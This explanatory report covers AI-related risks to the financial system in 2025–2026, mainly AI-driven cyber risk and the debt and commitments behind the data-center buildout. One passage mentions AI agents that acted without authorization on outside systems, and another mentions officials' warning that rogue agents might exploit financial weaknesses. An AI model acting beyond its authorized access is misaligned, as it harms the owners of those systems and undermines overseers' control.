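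By spring 2026, attackers' use of AI had become the more urgent concern. In April, the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Only selected organizations received it, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them.

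The Federal Reserve wrote in its May 2026 report that recent advances in the ability of language models and AI agents to "detect and exploit vulnerabilities" had created new challenges for financial institutions, market infrastructure and outside suppliers, though it did not name Mythos. This wording is more specific than the Council's in 2023 and describes the advances as having already happened. The Fed described a modest response, in which agencies would continue to coordinate and share information.

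The strongest official warning came from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. On August 31, 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

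Bailey asked firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, or in technology that they share, and said that dependence on highly concentrated suppliers made a system-wide disruption more likely. The Board also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal" (empty machines). Britain's National Risk Register illustrates the need with a worst case in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial system's hard drives, recovery could take years, and customers who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money. This scenario is meant for planning and is not a forecast.

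Bailey's warning came after AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acted without authorization on outside systems. Those incidents are good evidence that models can do damage, but there is much less evidence of actual damage to finance. Martin reports that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more software patches, but that no one had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

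A patch protects only the firms that install it, and it can alert attackers to a flaw that remains open everywhere else. More patches could mean that defenders are winning by finding and repairing flaws, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of greater risks for organizations that fail to keep up with the faster pace of patching. A large bank with a big security team is likely to keep up better than a small one, and a bank that relies on an outside supplier may have to wait for the supplier to act.

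According to EconoTimes, Vujčić said banks may face higher costs and constraints as they use AI for cyber defense. In late summer, the Financial Stability Board was still studying how financial firms could safely use the most advanced models for defense.

Market contacts in the Fed's November 2026 survey ranked cyberattacks among the risks with the most severe consequences, and mentions of them had risen sharply since spring, according to 樊's summary for Yicai. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that Barr also mentioned cyberattackers using AI and said rogue AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the financial system on their own.

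### Why opaque models make these risks harder to detect

The opacity of AI models can hide problems that affect many firms, although in 2023 the Council treated it mainly as a problem for the bank using the model. If a supplier's model starts to make errors, each customer sees only its own odd results and may blame its own data. If two funds' models share a source, neither fund can tell this from its own trades. If an attacker has tampered with a model, the result may look like an ordinary mistake.

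The Federal Reserve also said that market manipulation by an AI model could be harder to detect than familiar methods, such as submitting large numbers of orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, because the design is more complex and can hide the intent behind a trade. AI can also help investigators. Major electronic markets already use machine learning to look for manipulation, and generative AI could flag suspicious behavior and quickly explain in plain text what looks wrong.

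The Financial Stability Oversight Council noted that each technique for explaining a model's output has strengths and weaknesses, and it left banks responsible for dealing with any difficulty in explaining their models. Three years later, according to Reuters, Barr said that developers still struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable".

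Regulators could study herding without seeing inside the models by giving many firms' models the same hypothetical market events and comparing the responses. This would provide a rough estimate of r in the example above. They would have to repeat each test several times, because a generative model can produce different responses to the same events.

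## Risks from the AI investment boom in the Fed's reports

In its 2025 report, the Council briefly told financial institutions to watch their exposure to AI companies. This exposure can come from lending to data center builders or from holding shares whose price depends on AI profits. The Fed has examined it in more detail, first by reporting its market contacts' concerns and then in a section titled "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", published on November 13, 2026.

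According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), none of the five previous editions of the *Financial Stability Report*, going back to 2024, had a similar section. The closest was the November 2025 box on algorithmic trading, which covered how traders use AI, not how companies pay for it.

### What market contacts feared

The Federal Reserve reported that US trade policy was the most common worry among its 22 market contacts in spring 2025. Roland (2025) reported in *US Fed survey finds surge in market practitioners' concerns over AI* that concern about AI rose sharply over the next six months. It rose again in both 2026 surveys.

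| Survey | Contacts | Number who named AI | Main worries about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 7 (30%) | A change in sentiment toward AI, which had driven recent gains in share prices |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 10 (50%) | High AI valuations, as a possible trigger for a wider fall in markets |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 20 (87%) | High share prices, uncertain returns on investment, complex financing and AI-driven cyberattacks |

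In autumn 2025, contacts worried that investors might lose their enthusiasm for AI, which could bring "large losses" in markets, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), a summary by an association of Wisconsin accountants. A year later, the category was broader and covered the technology as well as the investment. Someone who feared an AI-driven cyberattack and someone who thought AI shares were overpriced both counted toward the 87%. Part of the increase may therefore come from the broader category, and the 20 people did not all fear the same event.

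Chance is a less likely explanation. If the Fed had drawn its contacts at random from a group whose views had not changed, a jump as large as the one from 10 of 20 to 20 of 23 would occur about 1% of the time. This is a rough guide because the contacts are not a random sample. Large jumps are also common in this survey. According to Roland, the number of contacts who named higher long-term interest rates rose from two (9%) to ten (43%) between spring and autumn 2025.

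In autumn 2026, 12 people named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, the next most common answer. Eleven named higher long-term interest rates, ten named cyberattacks, and ten named the sustainability of government debt, based on percentages in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a report from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. The contacts answered in September and October, before Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 as chief executive of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips.

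### From disappointing earnings to a weaker economy

The Fed said in November 2026 that share prices were high, partly because of enthusiasm for AI, though worries about companies' spending and borrowing plans had held them back somewhat. According to 樊, share prices had fallen over the past year relative to the earnings investors expected, because those expectations had risen. This makes shares look cheaper, but they are cheaper only if companies earn what investors expect. The ECB wrote in the same month that current valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

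An example with invented numbers shows why a modest disappointment can cause a large loss. Suppose a company is expected to earn $4 a share next year, and investors pay 25 times that amount, or $100. Then the forecast drops by 20%, to $3.20. Investors also become less confident about later growth and will pay only 20 times earnings. The share price falls to $64, a drop of 36%.

The Fed said an unexpected drop in profits could push down share prices, tighten credit and reduce investment, all of which would slow the economy. Investment in AI had been an important source of US growth in 2026, according to 信報財經新聞, so cuts to construction would reduce growth directly, even if borrowers repaid every loan.

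Funds that invest with borrowed money could make the fall worse. Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 million of assets with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of debt. If the assets lose 10%, the fund has $90 million of assets and $10 million of its own money, so its leverage, the ratio of the two, rises from 5 to 9. To get back to 5, it must sell $40 million of assets into a falling market.

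Hedge fund leverage in the autumn was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a few funds accounted for much of it. 樊 notes that these funds also trade US government bonds and interest rate derivatives, so a fund that lost money on AI shares might have to sell government bonds to repay its lenders.

The damage from a fall in share prices depends heavily on debt. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom, but the recession of 2001 was mild and no banking crisis followed. The fall in house prices before 2008 did far more harm, because households had borrowed to buy the houses and banks had lent heavily against them. This is why the Fed's new section on data centers is important. If the AI boom depends mostly on shareholders' money, a crash might resemble the one in 2000, but borrowing could make it more dangerous.

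### Who borrows, who guarantees and who holds the debt

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for "advanced computing", mainly data centers and their chips. This was about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade debt issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed put companies' outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, but could not give a full total because some of the lending takes place in private deals.

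The boom has not raised total business debt by much. Business debt kept slowly declining relative to the size of the economy, although it was still in the top quarter of its historical range, according to 樊. The extra interest that companies pay compared with the US government was below its long-run median, so lenders were not charging much for risk.

Large technology firms with good credit ratings issued most of the new debt. Some of them are hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud-computing data centers. Weaker companies also borrow, often with help from stronger ones.

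In a typical arrangement, a developer planning a data center sets up a special purpose entity, a separate company that owns only this project. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on the building before construction is finished, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. Lenders accept this because the rent will come from a company with strong credit, even if the developer has little money of its own. The hyperscaler gets a data center without issuing a bond. In the Fed's words, quoted by Lichtenberg, strong companies can support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets".

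Chip financing works in a similar way. A company that trains AI models may borrow to buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most AI computing, and pledge the GPUs as collateral. Old GPUs may not be worth much, so the lender wants protection. The GPU maker can provide a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the GPUs are worth less than an agreed amount at a later date.

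The riskier parts of the data-center debt end up with high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized firms). The largest US bank holding companies have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the sector. That figure covers large technology firms, data-center developers, special purpose entities, private credit vehicles and the utilities that supply the power.

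The $1 trillion measures the banks' exposure to AI, not their expected losses. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a fund that lends to new developers both count toward it, although the second is much more likely to go bad. The Fed's annual stress test evaluates the exposures of large bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Most of the riskier debt is outside the banks, so the test does not cover it.

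### Why the $3 trillion is not comparable with debt

The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which are binding promises that a company does not record as debt, at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion is in leases that the companies have signed but not yet begun. The other $2 trillion or more is in guarantees and purchase commitments, including take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it wants the goods.

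The same companies have roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt. EconoTimes reports that they had passed that amount by the middle of 2026, while Fed governor Michael Barr, in the speech that Lichtenberg quotes, expected them to pass it by the end of the year. The Fed warned, for several reasons, that the two figures are "not directly comparable", so they do not show that the companies' real debts are almost five times what they report.

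The $3 trillion is undiscounted, so it includes payments due over many years at face value. A promise to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, although at an interest rate of 6%, a company could cover all those payments with about $9.7 billion today. Ordinary debt is closer to a discounted figure, because the amount owed does not include all the future interest.

The companies will also receive the chips they have ordered and the use of the buildings they have leased, whereas a borrower has already received the money it owes. Accounting rules require a company to record a lease as a liability when the lease begins, so much of the hidden trillion will appear on balance sheets over time.

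A company pays on a guarantee only if something goes wrong. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta has both a lease and a residual value guarantee on the same data-center campus in Louisiana. Meta could owe both, and it includes both in its own maximum exposure. But it has recorded no liability for the guarantee, because it does not think a payment is probable.

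Cape Fear Advisors, an advisory firm, tried to rebuild the Fed's total from the seven companies' own filings. It reached $3.18 trillion:

- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, of which Alphabet accounts for $707 billion
- $1.14 trillion of leases that have not begun, including $329 billion at Microsoft
- $115 billion of guarantees for other companies, or about 4% of the total

The Fed did not publish a breakdown by company, so the firm had to guess what the staff had included, and its figures differ a little from the Fed's chart. They still suggest that most of the $3 trillion has little to do with other companies' debts and is mainly rent and orders for the seven companies' own businesses.

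That is only partly reassuring. A guarantee may never cost anything, but a company must pay rent and honor a take-or-pay contract regardless. If demand for AI disappoints, a hyperscaler could owe rent for many years on buildings it does not need. Its shareholders would take the loss first, but it could also affect the suppliers and developers that had borrowed on the strength of the hyperscaler's orders.

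Guarantees are also growing quickly. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building, where OpenAI is to pay the rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay, and the maximum declines over 20 years. The agreement nearly doubles the guarantees in Cape Fear Advisors' count, to $220 billion. Nvidia signed it seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart, and it is unclear whether the Fed included it. The $3 trillion excludes OpenAI's rent and SB Energy's own borrowing because neither company is one of the seven.

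### Circular financing

GPU designers and hyperscalers often own shares in the smaller companies whose debts they support. The Fed calls this "circular financing". For example, a chip designer might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The designer then reports $10 billion of sales. The AI company may need the chips, but it could buy them only because the designer provided the money. The ECB warned that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

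In a downturn, these ties could protect lenders. If a developer's tenant fails and a large technology company has guaranteed the rent, that company pays, and the insurers and bond funds that lent to the developer get their money back. The Fed accepted that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses" in this way, which would limit the damage to the rest of the financial system. It also said these firms' exposure might be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

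These two statements describe the same fact from the lender's side and the guarantor's side, because a company can absorb other people's losses only if it is exposed to them. The risk to the financial system depends on whether the guarantors would still be strong when lenders needed them. A fire insurer can pay for one house because the other houses are not burning. A chip designer that guarantees the value of GPUs is in a worse position, because weak demand for AI would probably lower the value of used GPUs and reduce its sales of new ones at the same time. Hyperscalers are safer guarantors because they also earn money from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud computing.

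Circular financing probably makes small failures less harmful to lenders. It gives much less protection against a general fall in demand for AI, which would affect the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

### How Fed officials have judged the boom

In November 2025, Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that the Fed was monitoring the scenarios raised in its survey and that he remained confident in the financial system, according to *Fed vice chair retains confidence in financial system amid ‘AI risk’* (Bulusu, 2025). In a speech that month, he contrasted the AI boom with the dot-com boom. Many dot-com companies had little or no profit, while the leading AI companies had established and growing earnings and had not so far relied heavily on debt. Jefferson expected the limited borrowing to contain the damage if investors turned against AI, but noted that this could change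 as companies borrowed more to build data centers.

Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, was more worried about prices that month. She thought unusually large falls in asset prices had become more likely, but considered the financial system resilient overall. Her warning covered several markets, including corporate bonds and housing, so it was not mainly about AI.

The first half of Jefferson's argument has held up better than the second. Hyperscalers still have strong cash flows, and the Fed said in November 2026 that these had reduced their need to borrow until that year. But they have since borrowed much more. The Fed now compares the data-center boom to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more network capacity than customers needed at first, and says the current boom might soon be larger.

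In November 2026, Barr was concerned more about how hard the debt is to trace than about how much of it there is. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), given in Milan, was his fourth talk devoted exclusively to AI in a year. According to Lichtenberg, Barr warned that opaque financing can make a selloff worse when investors lose confidence, because they cannot easily tell who bears the risk. For example, investors who do not know which insurer holds the bad loans may sell the shares and bonds of every insurer, including the healthy ones, instead of avoiding only the one at risk.

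Cape Fear Advisors' work partly supports Barr. A small firm could rebuild most of the $3 trillion from public filings, so the largest companies' commitments can be found with some effort. The private lenders and special purpose entities, where the weaker borrowers are found, are much harder to check.

On the day of Barr's speech, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said that Board staff had started to model AI scenarios, ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. The survey records which shocks people fear, and the data-center section measures how much companies have borrowed and promised, but neither estimates what would happen to banks, insurers and funds if AI revenue fell well short of expectations. The new scenarios could, if the staff have good enough data on who has guaranteed what.

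In November 2026 the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital close to record levels. It left its ratings of borrowing, financial-sector leverage and funding risks unchanged from May. It also said that the links among data-center builders, public credit markets, private lenders and special purpose entities had created vulnerabilities that needed close monitoring.

The reassuring judgment about banks applies less to the institutions that hold the riskier data-center debt. According to 樊's summary, leverage among life insurers was high by historical standards. Prices of business development companies had recently fallen, investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and some funds limited withdrawals. These lenders could have trouble financing new data centers even before any large AI borrower defaults.
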